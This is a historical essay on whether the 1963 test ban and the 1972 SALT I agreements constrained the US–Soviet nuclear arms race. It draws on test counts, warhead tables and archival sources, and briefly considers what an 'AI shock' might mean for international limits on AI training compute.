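# Whether Nuclear Agreements Made After Crises Constrained the Arms Race, and What That Suggests for AI

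## The crises, the treaties and what counts as constraint

In the decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting nuclear weapons. The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969–1972 (SALT I) produced the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for such missiles for five years. During this period, both countries kept testing bombs underground and fitted their missiles with more and more warheads. People have disagreed ever since about whether the agreements constrained the arms race.

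The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a scare could also push rival governments to negotiate over AI, and the nuclear agreements are an obvious precedent for what they might sign.

### From Cuba to the hotline and the test ban

The crisis was a confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, eventually announced on Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the weapons. Messages between the two capitals moved slowly throughout. One from Khrushchev took more than 12 hours to process, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013).

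The first agreement to follow dealt with this problem. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, soon called the hotline. The text, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021), provides for teleprinters at each end, a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The line opened on 30 August. It carried typed messages, as DW's *Ukraine war* points out, and the famous red telephone never existed. A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities.

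The idea of a direct communications link was older than the Cuban crisis. American diplomats had proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962. Soviet diplomats included something similar in their disarmament plan that July, but offered it only as part of the whole plan. In December, two months after the crisis, the United States proposed a separate agreement on the link, and the two sides reached one within about six months.

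The test ban had a much longer history. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The Federation of American Scientists' *Limited Test Ban Treaty* gives its yield as about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the inhabitants of a nearby atoll. Public protest grew through the 1950s, as the three nuclear powers of the time conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The Soviet Union first proposed a ban in May 1955, and the talks took eight years.

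The test ban talks stalled over verification. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American and British negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the Americans started from about 20 visits a year, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider six or even five, while the Soviets never offered more than three and sometimes offered none. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". An informal moratorium on testing, which had held since late 1958, ended when the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961.

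Both sides could detect tests in the air, in space and under water from a distance, so a ban on those alone needed no inspectors. This idea also predated the Cuban crisis. The United States had proposed it in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had turned it down. The crisis made both sides more interested in a deal but did not settle the dispute over inspections. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept some inspections, and the two sides then argued over how many. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow in a conciliatory speech, and on 2 July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections and accepted the limited ban instead. Negotiators then finished the treaty in ten days. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by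 80 votes to 19.

So the Cuban missile crisis was one of several causes of the test ban. Fallout had made open-air testing unpopular years before, and Kennedy also hoped a ban would restrain or at least isolate China, which was close to having a bomb. The crisis seems to have hastened an agreement that was already outlined and that left out the hardest part.

### Why SALT I is only loosely a product of the crisis

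Official American histories also begin the story of SALT with the Cuban missile crisis, when, in their account, both governments saw the danger of an unrestrained arms race. The connection is weaker here, because nearly ten years passed between the crisis and the agreements. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, discussed strategic arms talks in 1967, formal negotiations opened in November 1969, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the results in May 1972.

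The balance of forces had also changed. According to the State Department narrative in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the American missile force had stopped growing in 1967, at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 on submarines. The Soviet force was still growing. During the talks, its land-based missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500, at some 200 a year, and its submarine launchers quadrupled. By then each country could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other, so more missiles added little security at great expense. Rough parity also meant that neither side had to accept inferiority in a treaty. These conditions explain the timing of SALT I better than the memory of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis does, though that memory may have helped.

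Soviet negotiators proposed to discuss only missile defences, while the Americans insisted on at least a start on limiting offensive missiles. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, the two sides compromised on 20 May 1971, agreeing to combine a treaty on defences with a partial limit on offensive forces. Nixon and Brezhnev signed both in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

### Launchers, warheads and what the agreements limited

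A launcher is a silo or submarine tube that fires one missile. A warhead is a single nuclear explosive device. In the early missile age there were nearly as many launchers as warheads, because most missiles carried one warhead. MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, so warheads came to outnumber launchers.

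Suppose a country has 100 silos, each holding a missile with one warhead, so it can attack 100 targets. It then replaces every missile with a MIRVed one, which carries three warheads that can be aimed at different targets. The country still has 100 launchers, and its silos look much the same in satellite photographs, but it can now attack 300 targets.

The LTBT has the simplest terms of the three agreements. Article I, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and under Water* (1964), bans the parties from carrying out nuclear explosions in those three environments. It covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests, because an observer could not easily tell a peaceful blast from a military one. It permits underground explosions if they send no radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. The treaty has no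 end date, and a party can leave on three months' notice. Its preamble commits the signatories to keep negotiating towards an end to all nuclear tests "for all time". France and China did not sign.

The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that limiting defence can slow a race in offence. If one country can shoot down incoming missiles, its rival has a reason to build enough extra missiles to get through. The 1972 text, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, forbade a defence of the whole national territory. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The treaty also banned developing, testing and deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. It had no end date and lasted until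 the United States withdrew in June 2002.

The Interim Agreement was a five-year stopgap while the two sides negotiated a fuller agreement. Its text gives no number for the limit on each country's land-based missiles, though many accounts cite one. Article I bars both sides from starting new fixed silos after 1 July 1972, and an agreed statement lets them finish those already under construction. Each side was therefore limited to the silos it had already built or begun. For the United States that was 1,054. For the Soviet Union, the official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021) gives "an estimated" 1,618, while some other histories give 1,607, a difference of under one per cent that is too small to matter here. The agreement does give numbers for the submarine ceilings, in a protocol.

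| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers at the freeze | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the freeze | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed, if older launchers are retired in exchange | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The exchange rule was one for one, so the United States could have scrapped 54 old land-based missiles, built 54 submarine launch tubes and ended with the same total, 1,710.

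The higher Soviet numbers annoyed several American senators, but the United States led in strategic bombers and warheads, and the agreement limited neither. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it "ignored strategic bombers and did not address warhead numbers". It also did not cover mobile land-based missiles, and Article IV expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace the missiles they had. A statement attached to the ABM Treaty forbade interceptors that carry more than one independently guided warhead, but the negotiators agreed on no such rule for offensive missiles.

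Under both SALT agreements, each country used national technical means (its own satellites and sensors, operated from outside the other's territory) to check the other's compliance. This avoided the dispute over inspectors that had prevented a comprehensive test ban. Both countries promised not to interfere with these systems or hide forbidden work from them, and a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, handled complaints. Launchers were a convenient unit to limit because silos and submarines are large enough for satellites to count.

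### Four tests of constraint

People who argue over whether these treaties "worked" are often answering different questions. It helps to separate four.

1. Compliance: did both sides obey the text?
2. Trend: did the activity change direction or pace after the agreement?
3. Counterfactual: did the states do less than they would have done without the agreement?
4. Main competition: did the agreement slow the contest that mattered most to the rivals, here the effort to build more and better means of destroying the other side's targets?

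Compliance is the easiest thing to check, but it shows the least about constraint. In 1978 the US Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, sent the Senate a report on Soviet behaviour under SALT I. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press article, the report conceded that the Soviets had taken full advantage of loopholes but found no clear-cut violations. Even the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a hostile review of the same report, acknowledges that the Soviets admitted they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They did so in the Standing Consultative Commission before the Americans raised it, and agreed to hold back new submarines until they had caught up.

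Heritage's stronger complaint concerns the SS-19, a Soviet missile that broke no rule. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Americans issued a definition, which the Soviets did not accept. The Soviet Union then began replacing the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100. Silos could legally grow by 10 to 15 per cent, but making a silo 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper increases its volume by about 52 per cent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, maintained that the allowance applied to only one dimension. American intelligence did not find that the Soviets had exceeded it. Heritage judged that the new missiles offended the spirit of SALT I as Americans understood it, "but not its letter".

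The trend test gives different results for the two countries. American launcher numbers had been flat for five years before the freeze, so the Interim Agreement made no visible difference to them. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, so the ban on new silos meant a sharp break in its trend. But the treaty may not have caused that break. The Soviets may have been close to the number they wanted, in which case the treaty recorded a decision they had already made. Only the counterfactual test addresses this possibility, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. The ABM Treaty raises the same difficulty. It allowed two defensive sites and the full American plan had 12, but the United States might not have built the other ten even without the treaty.

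Countries can comply with an agreement without limiting their main competition. If a country with 100 single-warhead missiles signs a freeze on launchers and then puts three warheads on each missile, satellites will confirm that it has complied, but its rival will face 300 warheads instead of 100. The Interim Agreement allowed both sides to do this, and the United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) when it signed.

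People can disagree about what the main competition was. A parent worried about radioactive fallout in 1962 cared most about open-air testing, and the LTBT ended it for the three countries that signed first. That was an achievement in public health, but it is weak evidence that the treaty constrained the arms race, because weapon designers could continue testing underground.

### Four views, and the question for AI

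Some argue that the treaties redirected the arms race, moving tests underground and shifting missile competition from launchers to warheads. Others argue that the treaties restrained what they covered, and that critics blame them for failing to do things they were never meant to do. Some who accept that the early agreements were narrow think they laid the groundwork for deeper ones by giving the two rivals practice in negotiating and checking limits. Sceptics reply that states sign only agreements that suit their rivalry, so good compliance may show only that a treaty required little.

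The views lead to different expectations about AI. An "AI shock" here means an AI incident or demonstration alarming enough to put international limits on the agenda. Cuba suggests that governments might respond quickly, but also that they might choose a measure that is already drafted and easy to verify. For AI, that measure would most likely be a cap on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, since most draft limits would cap it. Governments could comply with such a cap while their developers looked for gains in whatever it didn't count. It is unclear whether an AI shock would lead governments to limit the competition itself or only one part of it, as the freeze on launchers did.

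## The view that the test ban only moved testing underground

The LTBT left underground testing legal, and some of its critics think that this exemption undid the ban. The American journalist I. F. Stone wrote in The New York Review of Books in May 1970 that the arms race had "merely moved underground", and that what had seemed "a minor loophole" had opened into "an enormous cavern". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes Richard Rhodes, a historian of nuclear weapons, who judged that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race" because it allowed underground tests. But Rhodes credits it with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests more expensive.

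In *New Roads to Disarmament*, Alva Myrdal (1967), the Swedish minister in charge of disarmament, called the treaty the greatest disarmament success so far. But she explained that the exemption mattered so much because both superpowers already had more bombs than they could use and now competed over the quality of their weapons, which they improved by testing. She wrote that tests were "not only continuing but increasing in frequency and yield". She also doubted that the treaty had much to do with the danger in Cuba, where nobody had been worrying about fallout. She thought a government that learned from Cuba would have sought a rule against placing nuclear weapons in new countries.

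Rhodes and Myrdal claim that the treaty failed to slow the arms race. Stone claims that it made the race worse, and Burr and Montford lean toward that view when they write that it helped both arsenals develop "by making underground nuclear tests a routine event". The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

### Counting the tests

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists, by country and year, every test that governments or international bodies have announced or reported. The United States carried out 188 tests from 1951 to 1958, or 23.5 a year. From 1964 to 1970, the first seven full years under the treaty, it carried out 314, or about 45 a year. The United States carried out 683 of its 1,030 tests after 1963, and the Soviet Union carried out 494 of its 715.

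Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the period after 1963 was also longer. The United States tested for another 29 years at an average of 23.6 tests a year, almost exactly its rate in 1951–58. The increase came in the 1960s, and from 1971 onwards the country never held more than 27 tests in a year.

The choice of baseline matters too. Between the end of the 1958–61 testing pause and the end of 1962, the two countries held a combined 244 tests.

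| Average tests a year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 23.5 | 10.3 |
| 1961–62 (the surge alone) | 53.0 | 69.0 |
| 1959–62 (the pause and the surge) | 26.5 | 34.5 |
| 1964–70 (after the treaty) | 44.9 | 15.7 |

Anyone who treats the surge as normal will conclude that testing fell after the treaty, by about 15 per cent in the United States and by more than three quarters in the Soviet Union. But some of the surge was presumably a backlog from the pause. If we average the two together, the American rate still rose by about 70 per cent, while the Soviet rate fell by more than half. Against 1951–58, Soviet testing rose by half. Against the whole period from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the end of 1962, when the average was 15.8 a year, it hardly changed. So the American numbers support the critics on every baseline except the surge itself, and the Soviet numbers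 settle very little. (Counts also ignore the size of the explosions, which defenders of the treaty think matters more.)

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and Stone both noticed at the time that testing had become more frequent, but Stone's figures exaggerated the increase. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American test programme, told him in April 1970 that the United States had conducted 98 tests before the treaty and 210 since. Those figures covered only announced tests. The government declassified the others in 1993 and 1994, according to the Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests*. The full count is 347 American tests up to the end of 1963 and 314 in the next seven years, so the ratio of later to earlier tests was nearer one to one than two to one.

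A bigger problem for Stone's argument is that the United States had moved its testing underground before it signed the treaty. The Department of Energy dates year-round testing in Nevada to September 1961. Every test on American soil since July 1962 has been underground, and the open-air tests in the Pacific ended that November. All 47 American tests in 1963 were therefore underground, and the pace stayed about the same afterwards, with 45 in 1964, 38 in 1965 and 48 in 1966. The treaty did stop the United States from resuming open-air tests.

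The Soviet Union did move its testing underground after the ban. It had held 221 tests by the end of 1962, and the Arms Control Association counts 219 Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which leaves two underground. The same subtraction gives 85 underground tests for the United States.

### Why the military accepted the treaty

This lead in underground experience helps to explain why American commanders tolerated the ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, judged a limited ban "militarily disadvantageous" in the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), written as the Moscow talks began. The ban would stop the United States testing very large bombs, of 10 to 100 megatons, in which they thought the Soviets were ahead. It would also rule out some experiments on how well missile silos survived a nearby explosion, how reliably warheads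 got through defences, and how well defensive missiles worked. But they disliked it less than a full ban, because underground tests would keep the weapons laboratories active and their key scientists in place, and the United States would start with an advantage.

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, made the same point to the Senate. He said that confining the Soviets to underground tests, where they had less experience, would "at least retard Soviet progress" and so prolong American superiority. He had spent several days reviewing the treaty with the Chiefs. According to a memoir by his press officer, which Stone quotes, the Chiefs came to agree that unlimited testing was letting the Soviet Union catch up.

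The Chiefs still wanted something in return, and they were in a position to ask, because the treaty needed two thirds of the Senate and would probably have failed if they had testified against it. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, prints the four "safeguards" on which they insisted:

1. "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground testing, to improve American weapons in every area of military importance;
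2. modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
3. facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required it or the Soviets broke the treaty;
4. better means of monitoring the treaty and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Kennedy promised all this in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 10 September 1963, two weeks before the vote. The letter won over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, who in Medalia's account then persuaded the rest of the Senate. Some people at the time noticed that the bargain was odd. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told senators that the treaty would probably increase the military budget. Senator George McGovern, who supported the treaty, complained that a casual observer might think the Senate was approving it "so that we can accelerate the arms race".

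The Pentagon was already working on the first safeguard. In August 1963, Roswell Gilpatric described the plans to Richard Russell, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, in *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)*. The number of tests is still blacked out, but Gilpatric thought it somewhat low because the restrictions on atmospheric testing had added new requirements to the underground programme. Officials were preparing extra underground tests "of higher yield" and more elaborate "effects tests", which measure what a nuclear explosion does to military equipment. He expected the Soviet Union to speed up its underground programme too. I know of no better evidence for the critics' view than this letter, which shows a senior official planning underground tests to make up for those the treaty would ban, before the Senate had voted on it.

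A footnote to the published letter records what McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said at a White House staff meeting that month during a discussion of how to define an underground test. Bundy wanted to keep the American position as vague as possible because nobody knew what the country would need to test in ten years' time. He said the success of treaties depended on their "artful interpretation". The quotation comes from a colleague's notes and may not be exact, but it fits what Gilpatric told Russell openly, that the rules for American tests would be no stricter than the spirit of the treaty.

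Stone took the safeguards as proof that the treaty had intensified the race. But the United States tested at about the same pace after the treaty as it had in 1963, so the Chiefs seem to have secured a programme that already existed. Stone also pointed to McNamara's announcement, during the treaty hearings, that the United States would go from just over 500 missiles to more than 1,700 by 1966. But he acknowledged that the Kennedy administration had set that target in 1961.

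### What the underground tests produced

Weapon designers used many of the tests to get more explosive power out of smaller, lighter warheads. A missile can lift only a certain weight, so lighter warheads let it carry more of them, and MIRVs depended on this. The first American missiles with MIRVs were Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon, which carried about ten.

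Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, credited MIRVs and missile defences to underground testing. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1971 that without the tests held since 1963, the country's missiles would have been at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets, and an effective missile defence would most likely have been impossible. Medalia quotes this as evidence that underground testing had proved more valuable than people expected in 1963. Walske was answering questions about a possible full ban, so he had a reason to emphasise the tests' value. Stone, who had no such reason, also thought that underground testing had perfected MIRVs and missile defences. Later tests contributed to the neutron bomb, a warhead that produces more radiation and less blast.

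The Department of Energy classes 891 of the 1,149 American detonations from 1945 to 1992 as weapons development, another 100 as effects tests, and only 88 as safety experiments.

Some of what the Chiefs had expected to lose turned out to be possible underground. By 1970, according to Stone, American scientists were conducting underground tests of devices for getting past missile defences, and had begun underground explosions in the megaton range. In January 1976 President Ford relaxed the third safeguard, requiring the country to maintain only a "basic capability" to resume atmospheric tests. Medalia explains that he did this partly because underground testing had made atmospheric tests less important. The very largest bombs remained hard to test, but the Americans did not much want them. McNamara had told the Senate in 1963 that smaller and more accurate weapons were far more efficient.

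All this is good evidence that the treaty did not prevent the most important new weapons of the following decade. But it does little to show that the treaty helped to produce them, since the United States would presumably have developed MIRVs even without a test ban.

### Fallout and public pressure

Critics also blame the treaty for removing the main reason ordinary people cared about testing. Stone thought the campaign of the 1950s had succeeded because strontium-90, a radioactive element in fallout, had turned up in babies' milk. Once the superpowers stopped testing in the open air, campaigners had only the general danger of nuclear war to talk about, and support "evaporated rapidly".

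The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* (1985) also says that the treaty reduced the pressure for a full ban, both in the United States and abroad. Governments made little serious effort to negotiate one for the next 14 years. In Britain, a writer in *The Spectator* (1974) recalled that people had quickly forgotten the Aldermaston marches, the country's best-known protests against nuclear weapons, and that a steady supply of disarmament news had reassured them. SIPRI's *Ten Years of the Partial Test Ban Treaty 1963–1973* (1973) called the signatories' promise to seek an end to all testing "a dead letter". A comprehensive treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but has not entered into force.

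Secrecy probably helped the issue fade. The AEC did not announce every American test, and its announcements made it seem that the Soviet Union had nearly stopped testing. By April 1970, it had listed only three Soviet tests since the treaty, plus 35 "seismic signals" from known Soviet test sites. The Arms Control Association now counts 94 Soviet tests for 1964–69 alone.

The sequence of events fits the critics' explanation, though it can't show how much a sustained protest movement would have achieved. Public alarm peaked in 1961–62, when the two countries were exploding enormous bombs in the open air, and even then they could not agree on a full ban.

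### Whether a full ban was possible in 1963

Defenders of the treaty reply that nobody gave up a full ban to get it, because the two sides were too far apart on inspections. But by 1963 the two sides were close on the number of inspections to allow. According to the National Academies, some participants thought five inspections a year was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it.

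Agreement on five inspections would still have left other issues unresolved. The Americans wanted eight to ten "black boxes" (automatic seismic stations to detect explosions) on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered to accept three. The two sides had not agreed on how inspectors would work or how much they could see. The American government also had not decided what to do about Project Plowshare, its programme of nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which a full ban would have threatened.

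The technical worry was also real. Gilpatric told Russell that American instruments could detect an underground Soviet explosion of about one kiloton in hard rock, but that in dry, loose ground the explosion had to be 10 to 20 kilotons. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 34 senators proposed a resolution in favour of a partial ban in late May 1963. The British minister William Waldegrave wrote in a United Nations publication 25 years later that, for Harold Macmillan's government, the partial treaty represented "the failure of larger hopes".

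So a full ban was probably out of reach in the summer of 1963. But inspections were only part of the reason, and some of the American case for them rested on a mistake. After underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that small explosions would be much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than scientists had thought. But the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford report that, because the work was so secret, several years passed before anyone found the error.

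Many who raised doubts about verification also wanted testing to continue. In January 1959, AEC chairman John McCone suggested that the United States ban atmospheric tests but continue underground ones until the verification problem was solved. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs argued that the country could maintain its superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments", an objection that more inspections could not have met. A committee of the Federation of American Scientists, chaired by the former Pentagon official Morton Halperin, later wrote that much American opposition to a full ban "does not arise from fear of Soviet cheating" but from the wish to develop new weapons and keep the laboratories going.

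The talks that President Carter opened in 1977 support this. Negotiators got around the old dispute over inspections by letting either side request any number of them and letting the other refuse if it explained why. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to accept ten automatic seismic stations. The weapons laboratories still opposed a ban, senior officers worried about the reliability of ageing warheads, and the administration put off difficult decisions to protect its next missile treaty, SALT II. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then ended any prospect of agreement.

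## The view that SALT I left the warhead race open

MIRVs are also central to the case against SALT I, which "limited neither MIRVs, nor warheads", according to the Department of Defense's official history. Critics conclude that the Interim Agreement froze launchers just as warheads became the better measure of what each side could destroy.

American officials argued over a MIRV ban from 1967 to 1971, and both governments formally proposed one in 1970, so MIRVs were not forgotten. How those proposals failed matters because leaders who deliberately keep a weapon out of a treaty make a different mistake from negotiators who overlook it.

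### How MIRVs escaped a ban

President Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965. Using American archives, Kieninger (2016) explains in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that officials justified it as a cheap way to add firepower and as a hedge against Soviet missile defences, which large numbers of warheads could overwhelm. McNamara and the State Department disliked the idea because the Soviet Union would copy it. In January 1967 State Department experts proposed a ban on testing any new kind of weapon, which would have covered MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs replied that such a ban would need inspectors on Soviet soil.

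Any ban on MIRVs depended on monitoring flight tests. Radars and satellites can detect a missile releasing several warheads in flight, but not how many warheads a missile carries in its silo. So if neither side had tested MIRVs, each could be fairly sure that the other had none. A Pentagon official made this point in a memorandum written before the first American test and now in the National Security Archive. After testing, the official warned, "there would be no way to ban them" without very intrusive inspections. According to the memorandum, waiting to test would cost the Air Force $5–10 million and the Navy nothing, and both services thought they could still have their missiles ready on time.

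The United States ran its first MIRV test anyway, on 16 August 1968. Days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the arms talks planned for that autumn did not take place. Nixon then took office and spent most of 1969 working out a new position. By June 1969 the Air Force had flown seven tests of Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and scheduled 21 more for the next 12 months.

Some politicians saw that there was little time left to stop MIRVs. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, urged Nixon to propose an immediate halt to MIRV tests on both sides. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the President that a halt would limit his options. Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was about to lead the American delegation, wanted to go further than Brooke. His plan, "Stop Where We Are", would have frozen launchers and banned both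 MIRVs and missile defences.

The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record Smith defending the broad approach at a White House meeting on 17 July 1969. Kissinger asked why anyone should prefer the most comprehensive agreement to a more limited one. Smith answered that if an agreement leaves some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and might fool yourself into thinking you had achieved something. He added that wide restrictions give earlier warning of cheating, because any new missile would be suspicious.

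Smith uses "permitted channel" to mean a form of competition that an agreement leaves open. Kissinger repeated the point in his summing-up. The Joint Chiefs found both options that included a MIRV ban unacceptable under any conditions.

There were also real technical difficulties. *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969), a memorandum from the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran American spy satellites, describes one. Officials wanted to forbid a rocket from releasing several objects in space, because MIRVs work that way, but could not find wording that would still let them operate their own intelligence satellites.

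Nixon had mostly made up his mind by then. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". He forbade Smith to raise them at the exploratory talks in Helsinki that November and December, and the Soviet delegation did not raise them either.

### The two proposals of 1970

Congress was still pressing for a MIRV ban, and the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both countries to suspend deployment of all strategic weapons. The American delegation therefore proposed a ban when full negotiations opened in April 1970, and the Soviet delegation responded with one of its own.

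| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | banned | allowed |
| Production | allowed | banned |
| Deployment | banned | banned |
| On-site inspection | required | none |

Each government had proposed a ban that suited its own position. The United States had nearly finished testing MIRVs, and its proposal would have allowed it to manufacture and store thousands of them while barring the Soviet Union from the tests it needed to develop one. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviets catch up in testing, and the Americans would have had no way to check what Soviet factories were making.

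An American negotiator later told the broadcaster WGBH that the delegation had asked to add a production ban to its offer and Washington had refused. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the delegation, said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that the American terms were so onerous that the Soviets were virtually certain to reject them. The United States did not know how it would carry out the inspections it was demanding. Kieninger argues that Kissinger added the inspections to make sure the Soviets would refuse.

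White House officials gave a different account in *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), prepared for the signing. They wrote that they had tried to limit MIRVs and that the Soviets had in effect rejected the attempt by refusing essential inspections. But Nixon's General Advisory Committee on arms control had told him in June 1970 that inspections would add very little. Kieninger's reading of Kissinger's motive is an inference, though it fits what Nixon had said on the telephone six months before the talks.

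The committee tried again in a letter of 1 December 1970, which is filed with the reply from Kissinger (1970). Its chairman was John McCloy, who had advised presidents on disarmament for years, and its members included Dean Rusk, Johnson's Secretary of State, and William Casey, who later ran the CIA. The Soviets had just begun testing their largest missile, the SS-9, in a way that looked like the start of a MIRV programme. An older version of the SS-9 carried three warheads, none accurate enough to destroy a missile silo. The committee reasoned that if the Soviets stopped testing before they made the warheads more accurate, American monitoring could give "adequate assurance" that they had no accurate MIRV.

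The committee proposed a temporary standstill, in which the Soviet Union would stop flight tests and the United States would hold back some of its own deployment while the two sides negotiated. Its main reason was self-interest, since Soviet MIRVs would put the whole Minuteman force at risk, and replacing that force would cost tens of billions of dollars. The members also warned that the public might find an agreement "cynical and deceptive" if it allowed "a manyfold increase" in warheads.

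Kissinger answered on Christmas Eve that the Soviets had been "extremely coy" about their own proposal and might not mean it. He promised that officials would consider the committee's points in a review of American missile forces. In May 1971 McCloy wrote to Nixon again, warning that simple ceilings on missiles would leave MIRVs unrestricted. That month Nixon announced the outline of a deal with such ceilings.

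When Kissinger explained the finished Interim Agreement to senators in June 1972, he presented the gap, Smith's permitted channel, as an advantage. He said the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States was ahead.

### From 1,710 launchers to more than 7,000 warheads

Before MIRVs, the United States could attack 1,710 targets with the missiles in its 1,710 launchers. Most of its Polaris submarine missiles already carried three warheads, but all three fell around the same target. By the late 1970s, the United States had put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, in 550 silos, and Poseidon missiles, with about ten each, in 496 tubes on 31 submarines.

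| | Launchers | Targets before MIRVs | Targets after MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos refitted with Minuteman III | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Other silos | 504 | 504 | 504 |
| Tubes refitted with Poseidon | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| Other tubes | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

The number of targets more than quadrupled while the number of launchers stayed the same. Poseidon accounts for about four fifths of the increase.

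The *Historical Statistics of the United States*, a standard reference, gives 7,728 warheads for American long-range missiles in 1977. The calculation above comes within two per cent of that, at 7,594, if we count all three warheads on each remaining Polaris. The figure from before MIRVs is less certain. *Historical Statistics* gives 1,630 submarine warheads in 1970, but the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* gives 4,452. The higher figure would mean nearly seven warheads on every submarine missile before Poseidon had gone to sea, so the lower one is the better guide to what the submarines carried.

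Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, used similar arithmetic in June 1972 when he wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to explain why the United States had accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. He said the 1,710 American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. He was right that the United States had a large lead, but both figures look high. The reference work gives 5,002 American missile warheads for 1972 and 6,254 for 1973, so Haig was describing a force that the United States did not quite have yet. The Soviet Union had about 2,360 launchers at the freeze and no MIRVs, so he must have been counting bombers, or clusters of warheads that all fell on one target, or both.

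These are the American totals for selected years up to the late 1980s, from the same series:

| | Land-based missile warheads | Submarine missile warheads | All missile warheads | Bomber weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,096 | 1,630 | 2,726 | 6,421 |
| 1972 | 1,726 | 3,276 | 5,002 | 7,360 |
| 1977 | 2,251 | 5,477 | 7,728 | 6,592 |
| 1982 | 2,246 | 5,006 | 7,252 | 5,820 |
| 1987 | 2,415 | 5,914 | 8,329 | 6,624 |

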